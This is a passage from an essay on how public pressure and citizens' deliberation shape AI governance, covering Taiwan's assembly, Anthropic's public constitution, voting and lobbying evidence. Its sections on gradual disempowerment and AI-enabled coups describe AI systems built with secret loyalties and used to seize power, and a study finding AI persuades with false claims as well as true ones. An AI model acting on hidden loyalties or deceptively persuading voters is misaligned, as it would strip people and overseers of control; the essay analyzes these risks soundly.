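Accounts differ on where the proposals came from. Tang says the text message contained an open question about what to do, and an idea could advance only if everyone at a table could live with it. In Tang's account, three ideas remained after the final vote, more than 85 percent of members were happy with the package, and the rest could live with it. The ministry's report describes policy options that the organizers wrote beforehand and participants rated in surveys before and after the discussion. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu 2024) counts 436 people who completed both surveys.

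| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should use new technology to detect AI-generated content | 86% | 89% |
| Platforms should label posts that contain AI-generated content | 93% | 88% |
| Government should heavily fine platforms that harm information integrity by misusing AI | 90% | 86% |
| Government should suspend offending AI systems until someone has reviewed and corrected them | 90% | 84% |
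| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyze content | 83% | 56% |

Only the proposal on algorithms lost a large share of its support. On the others, the ministry would have learned nearly the same thing from an ordinary poll of the same people. The survey also did not settle whether companies or the government should take the lead. About 85 percent agreed that platforms should bear primary responsibility and 86 percent that the government should, so more than 70 percent must have agreed with both.

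### What the assembly added to the law

The cabinet approved an anti-fraud bill on May 9, 47 days after the assembly, and the legislature passed it on July 12. The law requires large platforms to verify who is advertising, disclose deepfakes in advertisements and remove fraudulent ones. Tang has said the law came two months after the assembly, which is closer to the timing of the cabinet's approval than of the final vote.

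The government had wanted a bill like this for some time. In 2023 Taiwan had already required online investment advertisements to name who paid for them, and made platforms share liability for victims' losses if they failed to remove illegal ads. The ministry's report says that the new bill was in line with public expectations, but it doesn't identify any clause that participants suggested. None of the proposals it reports support for mentions advertisements. If the bill had a 90 percent chance of passing anyway, the assembly could have raised that chance by at most ten percentage points.

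The assembly may have helped more by making the law easier to defend. In 2022 the government shelved a broader bill on online platforms after critics called it censorship. Tang says a country with Taiwan's internet freedom "simply cannot do top-down censorship", which is why the ministry asked the public what to do. A minister who can cite the views of several hundred randomly invited citizens is harder to accuse of silencing critics. This could have sped up the bill or reduced opposition to it, but the public record does not show whether any legislator changed position because of the assembly.

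Tang, citing official sources, says deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 percent during 2025. If that is correct, the law greatly changed behavior, though a count of fraudulent advertisements would not include scammers who moved to private messages.

### A model trained on the public's rules

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, tried to give the public more direct influence on AI. In 2023 they asked roughly a thousand Americans to help pick rules for Anthropic's AI chatbot, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants voted on one another's proposals through a website, without expert evidence or small-group discussion, so the process was closer to an interactive poll than to an assembly.

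Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe what happened next. The 1,002 participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements. Software then sorted participants into two groups with similar voting patterns and scored each statement by multiplying its support in the two groups:

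score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be included. Suppose group A is twice as large as group B, and a statement has 95 percent support in A and 60 percent in B. Overall support is 83 percent, but the score is 0.57, so the statement fails. A large enough minority could therefore block a statement, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. However, a minority too small or scattered to form its own group did not have this protection.

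The researchers rewrote the successful statements as a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. In Anthropic's method, an AI system picks the possible response that better fits a principle, and training makes the model more likely to respond that way. The researchers trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own, keeping everything else the same.

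About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution placed more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The two models scored almost the same on tests of language and mathematics, but the public model showed less social bias in all nine categories. Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness but slightly preferred the standard model on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53 percent of comparisons. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

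These results show that ordinary people can write a model's rules without making it noticeably less capable. However, the researchers had no direct way to measure how faithfully the model follows those rules. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows any particular principle.

Little of the public's constitution reached a product. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a long explanatory document. Anthropic said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude but mentioned no public vote. Even one principle in a popular model can affect many millions of conversations. However, rules for a chatbot's answers do not affect how fast Anthropic builds new models or whether it keeps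 control of them.

### AI as a mediator

Taiwan's software mostly managed the conversation, but AI can also draft statements for a group to agree on. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an experiment in *Science* with a system they called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Participants wrote down their opinions on a political question. The system drafted several group statements, predicted how each participant would rank them, and chose the one with the best combined ranking. Participants then criticized the statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups were less divided afterward.

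An AI mediator could let far more people deliberate at once, because human facilitators are expensive. But whoever trains the mediator could influence what a group appears to have agreed on. A frontier developer would therefore have a conflict of interest if it supplied the mediator for an assembly about frontier developers. Some proposals would also replace the participants with AI simulations of citizens, which Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticize in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*.

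### The EU panel and the Citizens' Track

On November 22, 2026, about 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU countries gave the European Commission 23 recommendations for strengthening democracy, after three sessions that began in September. AI was one of many topics, along with safer social media and civic education. On technology, the participants asked that people be able to benefit from new tools while governments manage the risks, according to Calea Europeană's *Cetățenii europeni propun 23 de recomandări pentru consolidarea democrației în UE*.

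The Brussels Times reported that the Commission promised the recommendations would inform its work on "democratic resilience" and build on an existing initiative, the European Democracy Shield. The Commission did not commit to adopting any of them. iDNES.cz's *Debata Evropské komise o budoucnosti EU není jen pro politiky* explained before the last session that handing over recommendations does not by itself create new rules. The Commission made a similar promise in May about another panel's 20 proposals on preparing for emergencies.

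The Citizens' Track on AI, supported by the Ada Lovelace Institute and other research and civic groups, campaigns to make citizens' deliberation part of international AI governance. In July 2026 it published recommendations for the next meeting of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, asking for practical steps to support a citizens' track there. In September it held workshops to design a toolkit for communities that want to run their own assemblies. The work is still preparatory, so it is too early to judge its influence on governments.

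### How often governments follow the advice

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, examined nearly 300 assemblies and similar bodies in 2020. In about three quarters of the cases where it had information on the results, authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. But it had this information for only a minority of cases, and governments that follow the advice have more reason to report what they did.

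An assembly can also look successful because officials adopt a large share of its recommendations, yet have changed little if they had already planned to do what it recommended. Joan Font and colleagues (2018) followed 571 proposals from public participation exercises in Spanish towns and found that cheap proposals and those that fit existing policy were more likely to succeed.

Assemblies have less effect when they recommend more ambitious changes. France's 2019–2020 climate convention made 149 proposals, which President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on "without filter". Journalists at the environmental site Reporterre later calculated that the government had adopted about a tenth of them unchanged, though the government claimed a much better record. The convention's members rated the government's use of their work 3.3 out of 10 on average. In Canada, a series of assemblies on online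 speech recommended a digital regulator and an ombudsperson. A 2024 bill would have created similar offices, but it died when Parliament was suspended in January 2025.

### Objections and possible remedies

Fewer than one in a hundred people who received Taiwan's text message sent a valid reply. A truly random sample of 447 would usually measure national opinion to within about five percentage points, but people who volunteer for an afternoon of policy discussion are unusual. About 88 percent of Taiwan's participants had been to college. The ministry wanted roughly 54 percent to need a computer or the internet at work, but 93 percent did. Tang describes the group as statistically representative, which is roughly true of gender, age and region. Organizers can recruit a more representative group by paying members and setting quotas for education and opinions. Britain's 2020 climate assembly,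 for example, chose its members partly by how worried they were about climate change.

Organizers also influence what an assembly considers. Taiwan asked how large platforms should use AI, and Anthropic asked for rules for a chatbot. Neither asked whether developers should slow down. Letting members add proposals helps, as it did in Anthropic's exercise. But moderators there discarded "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to do so. Some participants may have wanted Anthropic to add that ability.

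Many people also doubt that amateurs can make good decisions about a technical subject. Kris Rose, who works on AI at IBM and formerly worked at Meta, suggests that the public choose values and priorities and leave the technical work to experts (Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*). That division works for questions like how much risk to accept in exchange for faster medical research. It is harder to maintain when experts disagree about how large a risk is, as they do about the risk of losing control of AI.

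*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes giving citizens' choices more force through a council of 100 randomly selected Americans. After three months of training, the members would choose three constitutions for AI models, and a company would have to train its models on one of them to win certain valuable federal contracts. The plan has two weaknesses. Developers would write many of the constitutions on offer, and a company could still train a different, more dangerous model for its own use.

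In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political scientist Hélène Landemore (2026) calls for a global citizens' assembly with authority over the speed of AI development. The assembly would be independent of both governments and AI companies to protect it from the people it is meant to restrain, but it would still need governments to enforce its decisions. In practice, the United States and China would have to agree to slow down when an assembly of a few hundred people asked them to.

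## What the cases have in common, and whether public influence will last

Public pressure probably changed something in every case so far, but only the ozone treaty both reached the whole world and lasted for decades. The table has separate rows for the Austrian and American votes against building because their effects were so different.

| Case | Did the demand become policy? | Did conduct change? | Reach | Persistence |
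|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone treaty | Yes | Yes: countries stopped making nearly all the chemicals | Every country | Nearly 40 years, with stricter limits over time |
| Nuclear freeze | No | A little: softer language and perhaps earlier talks | Two superpowers | Weak: the 1987 missile treaty ended in 2019 |
| Zwentendorf vote | Yes | Yes: the plant never opened | One country | 48 years so far |
| Data center votes | Yes, in 40 of 41 measures | Partly: some developers must build elsewhere | Single towns and counties | From 180 days to ten years or more |
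| State AI safety laws | Partly, after vetoes and cuts | No clear evidence yet | Probably every large developer selling in the United States | Uncertain: Congress could override them |
| AI company employees | Often, by their own employer | Yes, but other companies could take over the work | Usually one company | Google's weapons pledge lasted under seven years |
| Citizens' assemblies | Partly, though Taiwan's government already wanted its law | Taiwan reports far fewer scams; Anthropic added one principle | One country's platforms or one company's chatbot | Anthropic replaced its list of principles within two years |

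### What separates strong effects from weak ones

Far more people marched and voted for a nuclear freeze than campaigned for an ozone treaty. The danger was easy to picture, and the campaign had only two governments to persuade. It still failed, so a frightening danger and a small number of actors are not enough. The ozone negotiators also had economic incentives to work with. Manufacturers could replace CFCs, the United States expected to gain even if it cut alone, and countries outside the treaty lost trade. The freeze campaign had nothing similar to offer a government that thought it needed more missiles.

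Substitutes for a product make restraint easier, but a campaign can fail when its target can replace the people who refuse. The Pentagon found another contractor when Google's employees objected, and a data center developer refused by one town can often build in another. Austrian voters avoided this problem because nobody could move the finished reactor to another country.

Public choices have more influence on AI developers when the developers would lose more by leaving. A developer would lose far more by leaving California than by leaving a small town, so state AI laws reach further than local votes. But the AI rules with the widest reach have so far required fairly little.

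Visible harm affects what a government regulates as well as whether it acts. Taiwan legislated against fake advertisements that people had seen, and American towns voted over utility bills, noise and water. Losing control of an AI system may cause no visible harm until late, although incidents such as the Hugging Face breach can serve as a warning.

Public pressure works best before a project has permits and before it has customers and investors who will defend it, although Austrians stopped the Zwentendorf plant after it was complete. The pressure also needs to produce a binding rule before the public loses interest, as it did with the American ozone law of 1977.

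These conditions fit the cases, but the cases can't prove them. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, and the table has only seven rows. Famous cases are also a poor sample of all attempts to influence policy. Larger studies can at least test whether public opinion and mass protest usually have much effect.

### Whether governments follow ordinary citizens

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes in American policy between 1981 and 2002. They checked whether the government made each change within four years, then compared the results with the views of people with median incomes, the views of people richer than 90 percent of the population, and the positions of interest groups.

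On its own, middle-income opinion predicted policy fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.64 (a larger coefficient means a stronger link between support for a change and its adoption). When Gilens and Page put middle-income people, the rich and interest groups into one model, the middle-income coefficient fell to 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the rich and 0.56 for interest groups. They concluded that average citizens had "little or no independent influence". On this view, ordinary people often get what they want, but only because richer people want it too.

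Bashir (2015) argued that the method could easily miss real influence. The two income groups' preferences correlated at 0.78 even after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error, and when two groups want nearly the same things, it is hard to tell which one the government is following. Bashir simulated data in which middle-income people had a true coefficient of about 0.4, more than half that of the rich, but the method produced an estimate of essentially zero in more than a fifth of the trials. Gilens disputes the simulation.

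Another critique, *When do the Rich Win?* by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, found that the rich and the middle class agreed about 90 percent of the time and that the rich won 53 percent of their disagreements, according to the Institute for Free Speech, a group that opposes limits on political spending. At those rates, the two groups would disagree on about 178 of 1,779 questions, and the rich would win about 94 of those and the middle class 84. Enns, another critic, found in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that even where the two groups differ, policy ends up about where it would if politicians listened only to the middle class.

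A near-even record of wins doesn't prove equal influence, however. The government adopted only about a third of the changes in the data, and Bashir notes that when the groups disagreed, average citizens supported the status quo more often than the rich did. Some of their wins may therefore have come from the difficulty of changing anything. Elkjær and Klitgaard, in *Economic Inequality and Political Responsiveness*, reviewed 1,163 estimates from 25 studies. Taken together, the estimates suggest that policy reflects the preferences of the rich more closely, but they vary widely. European studies find about as much inequality as American ones on average, according to WEALTHPOL's *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?*

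For AI, the difficulty of changing policy may matter more than the dispute over the rich. When at least 80 percent of middle-income Americans favored a change, it happened 47 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent when the same share of the rich favored one. A poll in which 64 percent of Americans say AI is moving too fast is therefore weak evidence that Congress will slow it down, just as 72 percent support did not produce a nuclear freeze. But the same difficulty protects existing laws, such as the Austrian nuclear ban that Zwentendorf's supporters failed to overturn.

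### The 3.5 percent rule

Protesters sometimes cite a rule that no government has survived a challenge in which 3.5 percent of the population took part at its peak. The rule comes from research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, who with Maria Stephan had studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. In the United States today, 3.5 percent would be about 12 million people. The nuclear freeze rally of June 1982 drew nearly a million, or about 0.4 percent of Americans at the time.

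*Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) warns against treating the 3.5 percent figure as a law. An uprising in Bahrain between 2011 and 2014 appears to have failed decisively, although more than 6 percent of the population joined it. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5 percent. The political scientist Alexei Anisin objected that the data leave out failed nonviolent uprisings, according to *3.5% rule* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Leaving out failures would make protest look more effective than it is. A protest's size may also be partly a result of its success, since people are more willing to join when the government already looks weak.

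The rule applies poorly to AI because the campaigns in the sample aimed to remove a ruler or gain independence. A government that wants to keep developing AI can give protesters a disclosure law and stay in office. Still, the research helps explain why mass protest can work. A large movement usually includes workers who can stop production, officials who can ignore orders, and relatives of the soldiers who would have to shoot. The movement has leverage only as long as rulers need people to do these jobs.

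### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that advanced AI could remove this need without any AI system rebelling or any person seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also do it without trying, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
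3. If AI does the work instead, the systems can function without satisfying people, and deliberate pressure such as a strike loses force.
4. Many of these systems already reward some harmful behavior, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. A loss of influence in one area spreads to others. A company that no longer needs workers, for example, can spend its profits on lobbying for laws that favor more automation.
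6. People eventually lose the ability to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps even to secure food and land.

Competition drives the process. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose to one that lets AI decide faster, and a country that relies on human soldiers may fear one that does not. Dafoe described the same selection for earlier technologies, but this time the arrangements that depend on people lose.

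Governments need their citizens' taxes, which gives them a reason to keep people educated and productive. They need citizens to serve as soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or allow a government to fall. They also need officials and judges, who use their own judgment in applying the law. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live largely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes. Their rulers can pay the army and the elite while ignoring most other people. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might do much the same.

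If, for example, all American workers went on strike for a month, most machines would soon stop too, and the country could lose nearly a month's output, or about 8 percent of the year's total. If AI ran the machines and human labor accounted for only 6 percent of output, instead of about 60 percent today, the same strike would reduce the year's output by about half of one percent. The government could easily wait for it to end.

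Taxing AI and sharing the money, the obvious remedy, would protect people's incomes, but it would also make them dependent on the state for a living when the state no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that redistribution would move the problem from the economy to politics. They also suggest stronger democratic institutions, required human oversight, and AI delegates that would represent people's interests at AI speed. They admit nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome. Limits on AI would cost money, so companies and countries would have a constant reason to get around them.

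### Votes and property without labor

Critics can reply that political power never depended on labor alone. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments in rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that greater reliance on oil did not generally make them less democratic. If they are right, the comparison with rentier states is much weaker, because a country with strong institutions may keep them after it stops needing its citizens' taxes.

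These examples count against the idea that disempowerment is automatic, but none of them tests the full argument, because no country has ever tried to keep a democracy going when its government needed almost none of its people. Retired people live among workers who have aging parents and expect to retire themselves. Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals, courts and army.

Property is another possible source of influence. People who own shares in AI companies would profit from automation even if they lost their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might become richer this way while losing control over the economy's direction. However, the richest tenth of American households own most of the country's stock, so this protection would be very uneven. Wealth can also lose its political power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy,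 which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

The argument also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while companies still needed many human workers, those workers would keep some leverage and have time to use it. Public pressure might cause such a pause, which is one reason to treat disempowerment as a risk rather than a forecast.

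The steps about competition and dependence seem plausible to me only in direction; how far they would go is much harder to predict.

### Coups without human supporters

Votes and property rights both depend on somebody enforcing them. If a president loses an election and refuses to leave, soldiers, police and officials have to decide whom to obey. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power without winning these people over.

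It describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone inside an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that other people later trust, including military robots. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that plans, hacks and designs weapons better than any human expert. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the report, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the people most likely to try.

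Democracies already have trouble stopping leaders who gather power slowly. Political scientists at the V-Dem Institute in Sweden studied 96 episodes of democratic decline between 1900 and 2019, and nearly 70 percent ended in authoritarian rule, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025). Most of the democracies that broke down later recovered, especially in the past 30 years. A ruler with a loyal AI army might prevent recovery, because soldiers could no longer change sides.

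This danger is more distant than some others, since armies still consist mostly of people and the report assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts. It may also be easier to prevent than gradual disempowerment. Governments could require military AI to refuse illegal orders and have several institutions share control of it. An AI system that reliably refused to help with a coup could be a better safeguard than a soldier who might be afraid to refuse. But outsiders would need to inspect the system to know whether it had a hidden loyalty.

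### AI and the contest for public opinion

Elections could also stay free while AI changes what voters want. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win cash prizes.

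The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and AI beat them by another 4.6 points. In a separate test, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as professional canvassers. Its advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. When the researchers limited AI to human typing speeds and message lengths, it did no better than coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

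Among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. If a campaign's chatbot held such conversations with a tenth of voters, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 1.3 points at first and 0.2 points months later. The initial shift could matter in a vote as close as Austria's in 1978 if the conversations took place shortly before it. But the participants were paid volunteers who typically chatted for 14 minutes, and most voters would probably ignore a political chatbot.

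AI could also help citizens organize. A small group could use it to read a long bill, answer thousands of questions or find the permit application for a data center before officials approve it. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could help grassroots activists compete with richer opponents. If both sides have equally good AI, though, the advantage may go to whoever can reach more people, which usually takes money. The companies that supply the AI could also decide which positions it will argue for, which would be a serious problem for a campaign to regulate them.

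### Laws that arrive after the technology has changed

Even if the public keeps its influence, it may use it too slowly. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the law takes effect in January 2027, a little over 12 months later. One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that AI can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every *d* months, then over a wait of *m* months it grows by a factor of:

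growth = 2^(*m*/*d*)

If the length of tasks AI can do doubles every four months, it would double about three times during New York's wait, an eightfold increase. AI that could do one-hour tasks when the governor signed the law would be able to do eight-hour tasks by the time the law took effect. The table also shows a longer doubling time of seven months.

| Wait | Months | Growth if length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
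|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, from signing to taking effect | 12 | 8 times | 3 times |
| Most of the SAFE AI Act, from enactment to taking effect | 18 | 23 times | 6 times |
| Irreplaceable's goal of federal rules by January 2030, from December 2026 | 37 | About 600 times | 39 times |

The last row assumes that a trend will continue for three years, which it may not. The danger from AI also doesn't rise in direct proportion to the length of the tasks it can do. Companies may start to comply before a law takes effect, as CFC producers did. But a legislature that writes detailed rules for today's models will probably be regulating quite different ones by the time the rules apply.

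Legislators can reduce the problem by giving a regulator power to update the rules, as New York did. Emergency powers like those in the FRONTIER Act would be faster still, because officials could respond without waiting for Congress to pass another law. Voters would then have less say over each decision, and more would depend on whom they elected to appoint those officials.

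## What one person can expect to change

Nearly every public choice about AI involves many people, so one person's act usually makes almost no difference. A person's influence is how much their act changes the chance of an outcome, and even a tiny change can still matter if enough depends on that outcome. Voting is the act whose influence is easiest to calculate.

### The chance of deciding an election

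Suppose *N* other people vote, and a forecaster draws a curve showing how likely each possible vote share is. Call the height of the curve at 50 percent *f*. One vote is 1/*N* of the total, so an exact tie corresponds to a slice of the curve with height *f* and width 1/*N*:

chance of a tie ≈ *f*/*N*

If the forecast is centered on 50 percent with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, about two thirds of results should fall between 47 and 53 percent. *f* is then 1/(0.03 × √(2π)), or about 13.3, and with 200,000 votes the chance of a tie is about 1 in 15,000.

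Voting instead of staying home is worth half that. If the other voters tie and officials would settle the tie by lot, one more vote raises the preferred candidate's chance of winning from one half to one. If the number of other voters is odd, they cannot tie, but the candidate may be one vote behind, and one more vote then raises the chance from zero to one half. Whether the number is even or odd, voting raises the candidate's overall chance of winning by about 1 in 30,000. This gain falls quickly as the race becomes less close.

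| Forecast share for the favorite | *f* | Gain from one more vote, with 200,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.3 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 53% | 8.1 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 56% | 1.8 | 1 in 220,000 |
| 60% | 0.05 | 1 in 7.8 million |

Many seats in the US House of Representatives look like the last row. In those districts the party primary may be the better opportunity, because fewer people vote and the result is harder to forecast. With 50,000 votes and a standard deviation of 6 points around an even race, the gain is about 1 in 15,000. But primary candidates often differ less, as Alex Bores and Micah Lasher did on AI.

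Real forecasts give a rough check on *f*. *A 10% swing in win probability corresponds approximately to a 0.4% swing in predicted vote* (2024) covers that year's presidential race. Moving the curve by 0.004 changes the chance of winning by about 0.10, so the curve's height near 50 percent is about 0.10/0.004, or 25. A House race has fewer polls, so its curve is wider and lower, and 13 is plausible for a close race.

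Forecasters don't know in advance which way a whole district leans, and their uncertainty covers several points of vote share. Some people arrive at far smaller chances of a tie because they leave out this uncertainty and treat each voter as a coin with a known bias. If each of 200,000 voters independently had a 51 percent chance of choosing the same candidate, the chance of a tie would be less than one in a hundred billion billion.

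The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024) describes a minimum that Toby Ord found for the chance of a tied election, in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*. It assumes only that the probability curve for a candidate's share of the vote has a single peak. If the underdog wins with probability *p*, the curve's average height over the half of the range where the underdog wins is 2*p*. A curve with one peak cannot be lower than that at 50 percent, so the chance of a tie in an election with *N* votes is at least 2*p*/*N*. If the underdog has a 10 percent chance of winning a race with 200,000 votes, the chance of a tie is at least 1 in a million. The minimum is of little use when the result is almost certain, and it does not apply to a secretly rigged election.

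One vote can affect the outcome of an election even though very close results go to a recount or a court. Recounts replace the exact line between winning and losing with a range of perhaps a few hundred votes. Each vote within that range shifts the chance of winning slightly, and the small shifts add up to about the same total as if a single vote could decide the result. Hacking and fraud also matter less than one might expect. Gelman (2016) calculated that a 1 in 1,000 chance of such interference would reduce a one-in-a-million chance of a decisive vote by about a thousandth of its value, or perhaps a tenth if cheats were most active in close races.

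In an American presidential election, a vote can be decisive only if the voter's state is tied and the winner needs that state's electoral votes. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) multiplied the probabilities of these two conditions for the 2008 election in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, using forecasts from a week before. A vote had about a 1 in 10 million chance of being decisive in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and 1 in 60 million for the average American. The forecaster Pierre-Antoine Kremp applied the same method to the 2016 election, which was closer.

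| State | Chance that the winner needs it | Chance of a tie if so | Chance that one vote decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire | 4% | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Pennsylvania | 17% | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| Ohio | 7% | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 20 million |
| California | 61% | 1 in 4 billion | 1 in 7 billion |
| Oklahoma | 3% | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 30 billion |

A winner was more likely to need California than any other state, but a vote there had almost no chance of deciding the election because the state was so unlikely to be close. Gelman considers the one-in-a-million figures solid and those around one in a billion speculative.

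### What a vote could be worth

Extending the calculation to AI requires guesses about what happens after the election. Suppose a voter lives in the evenly matched district and, to use two invented numbers, the seat has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding whether an AI safety law passes, and the law has a 1 in 1,000 chance of averting a catastrophe that would kill everyone.

1/30,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 8.2 billion lives ≈ 0.27 lives

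Saving about a quarter of a life is a lot of good for an hour spent voting. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that its top charities save a life for about $5,000, so the vote would do as much good as donating nearly $1,400.

If both invented numbers are ten times too high, the figure drops to 0.0027 lives, or about $14. Many people could do that much good by working an extra hour and donating the pay. If both are ten times too low, the figure rises to 27 lives. This range could justify anything from mild indifference about voting to treating a missed election as a disaster, and no poll or experiment can narrow it much. The value assigned to the seat may well be too high now, given the size of the new Democratic majority in the House.

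Doubt about whether a law would help or harm is a more serious problem than doubt about the size of its effect. If the law has a 60 percent chance of helping and a 40 percent chance of doing equal harm, the vote's expected benefit falls from 0.27 lives to 0.05. If the chance of helping is only 50 percent, the expected benefit is zero, and below that the vote does more harm than good on average. Someone who wants safer AI could reasonably be unsure whether the FRONTIER Act would help, since it would create federal audits but end some state rules. High stakes make it more valuable to work out which candidate is better, but they don't make a voter's guess more reliable.

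In 2007, Aaron Edlin, Gelman and Noah Kaplan made the general case for voting. The chance of deciding an election shrinks in proportion to the number of voters, while the number of people the result affects grows with it, so the two roughly cancel out. Voting is therefore worthwhile for someone who cares about others whenever the better candidate would benefit the average citizen more than voting inconveniences the voter. Most philosophers who have written on the subject disagree. Geoffrey Brennan and Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, whom the philosopher Zach Barnett cites, hold that the chance of casting the deciding vote will never motivate a rational voter. That seems right about Oklahoma in 2016, but not about a close district, where a 1 in 30,000 chance is far too large to treat as zero.

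### Calls, canvassing and marches

Researchers can measure the effects of some other civic acts more directly by assigning them at random. In 2011, a health group in Michigan campaigned for a bill requiring schools to adopt anti-bullying policies. In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) randomly assigned state legislators to receive no calls from the campaign, or 22, 33 or 65. A consulting firm telephoned constituents, described the bill, and put those who agreed through to their legislator's office. Legislators assigned calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those assigned none.

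Legislators who received 65 calls were no more likely to support the bill than those who received 22. The first few calls may have produced the whole effect, but the experiment did not test a single call. If all the calls contributed equally, each one raised a legislator's likelihood of support by about half a percentage point when there were 22 calls, and by less than 0.2 points when there were 65. Even a call that changes a legislator's vote changes the law only if that vote decides the outcome.

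In an earlier experiment in New Hampshire, e-mails from constituents raised legislators' support for smoke-free workplace bills by an estimated 20 points on critical votes, according to The Conversation's *Contacting your legislator*. But Bergan (2015), in *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, noted that Michigan's bullying bill got little press coverage and the parties had no clear positions on it. He expected smaller effects on publicized, polarizing issues. A 2024 state bill on AI audits was probably more like the Michigan bill than a vote in Congress on preemption would be now.

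Legislative staff also report that they listen. *Talking to Congress*, a review of this research, notes that fewer than 50 personalized messages can be enough for a congressional office to consider acting. That figure comes from the staff themselves, who have an interest in appearing responsive, and considering a request is far from granting it.

Who provides the information also matters. In the experiments in *Limits of Lobbying*, policy expertise influenced state legislators when it came from a legislative staffer, but legislators were wary of the same expertise from lobbyists. Donating to campaigns can also help people get meetings with senior officials. In Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, a political group asked 191 congressional offices to meet with its local members who had given to campaigns. The group told some offices, chosen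 at random, that the visitors were donors, and told the others only that they were constituents. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often for people they knew to be donors. The experiment did not measure whether the meetings changed any votes.

Volunteers who try to change voters' minds seem to achieve less than those who help supporters vote. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on whether canvassing, calls, mail and advertising changed people's choice of candidate. The average effect was about zero. They ran nine more experiments and got the same result. Campaigns did persuade people in primaries and on ballot measures, where voters cannot rely on party alone. A volunteer who cares about AI may persuade more voters in a primary or on a ballot measure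 about a data center than in a general election between a Republican and a Democrat.

Getting supporters to the polls is more predictable. If each conversation raises a supporter's chance of voting by four percentage points, which is within the range that canvassing experiments have found, speaking to 100 supporters adds four votes on average. In the evenly matched district, that raises the candidate's chance of winning by about 1 in 7,500.

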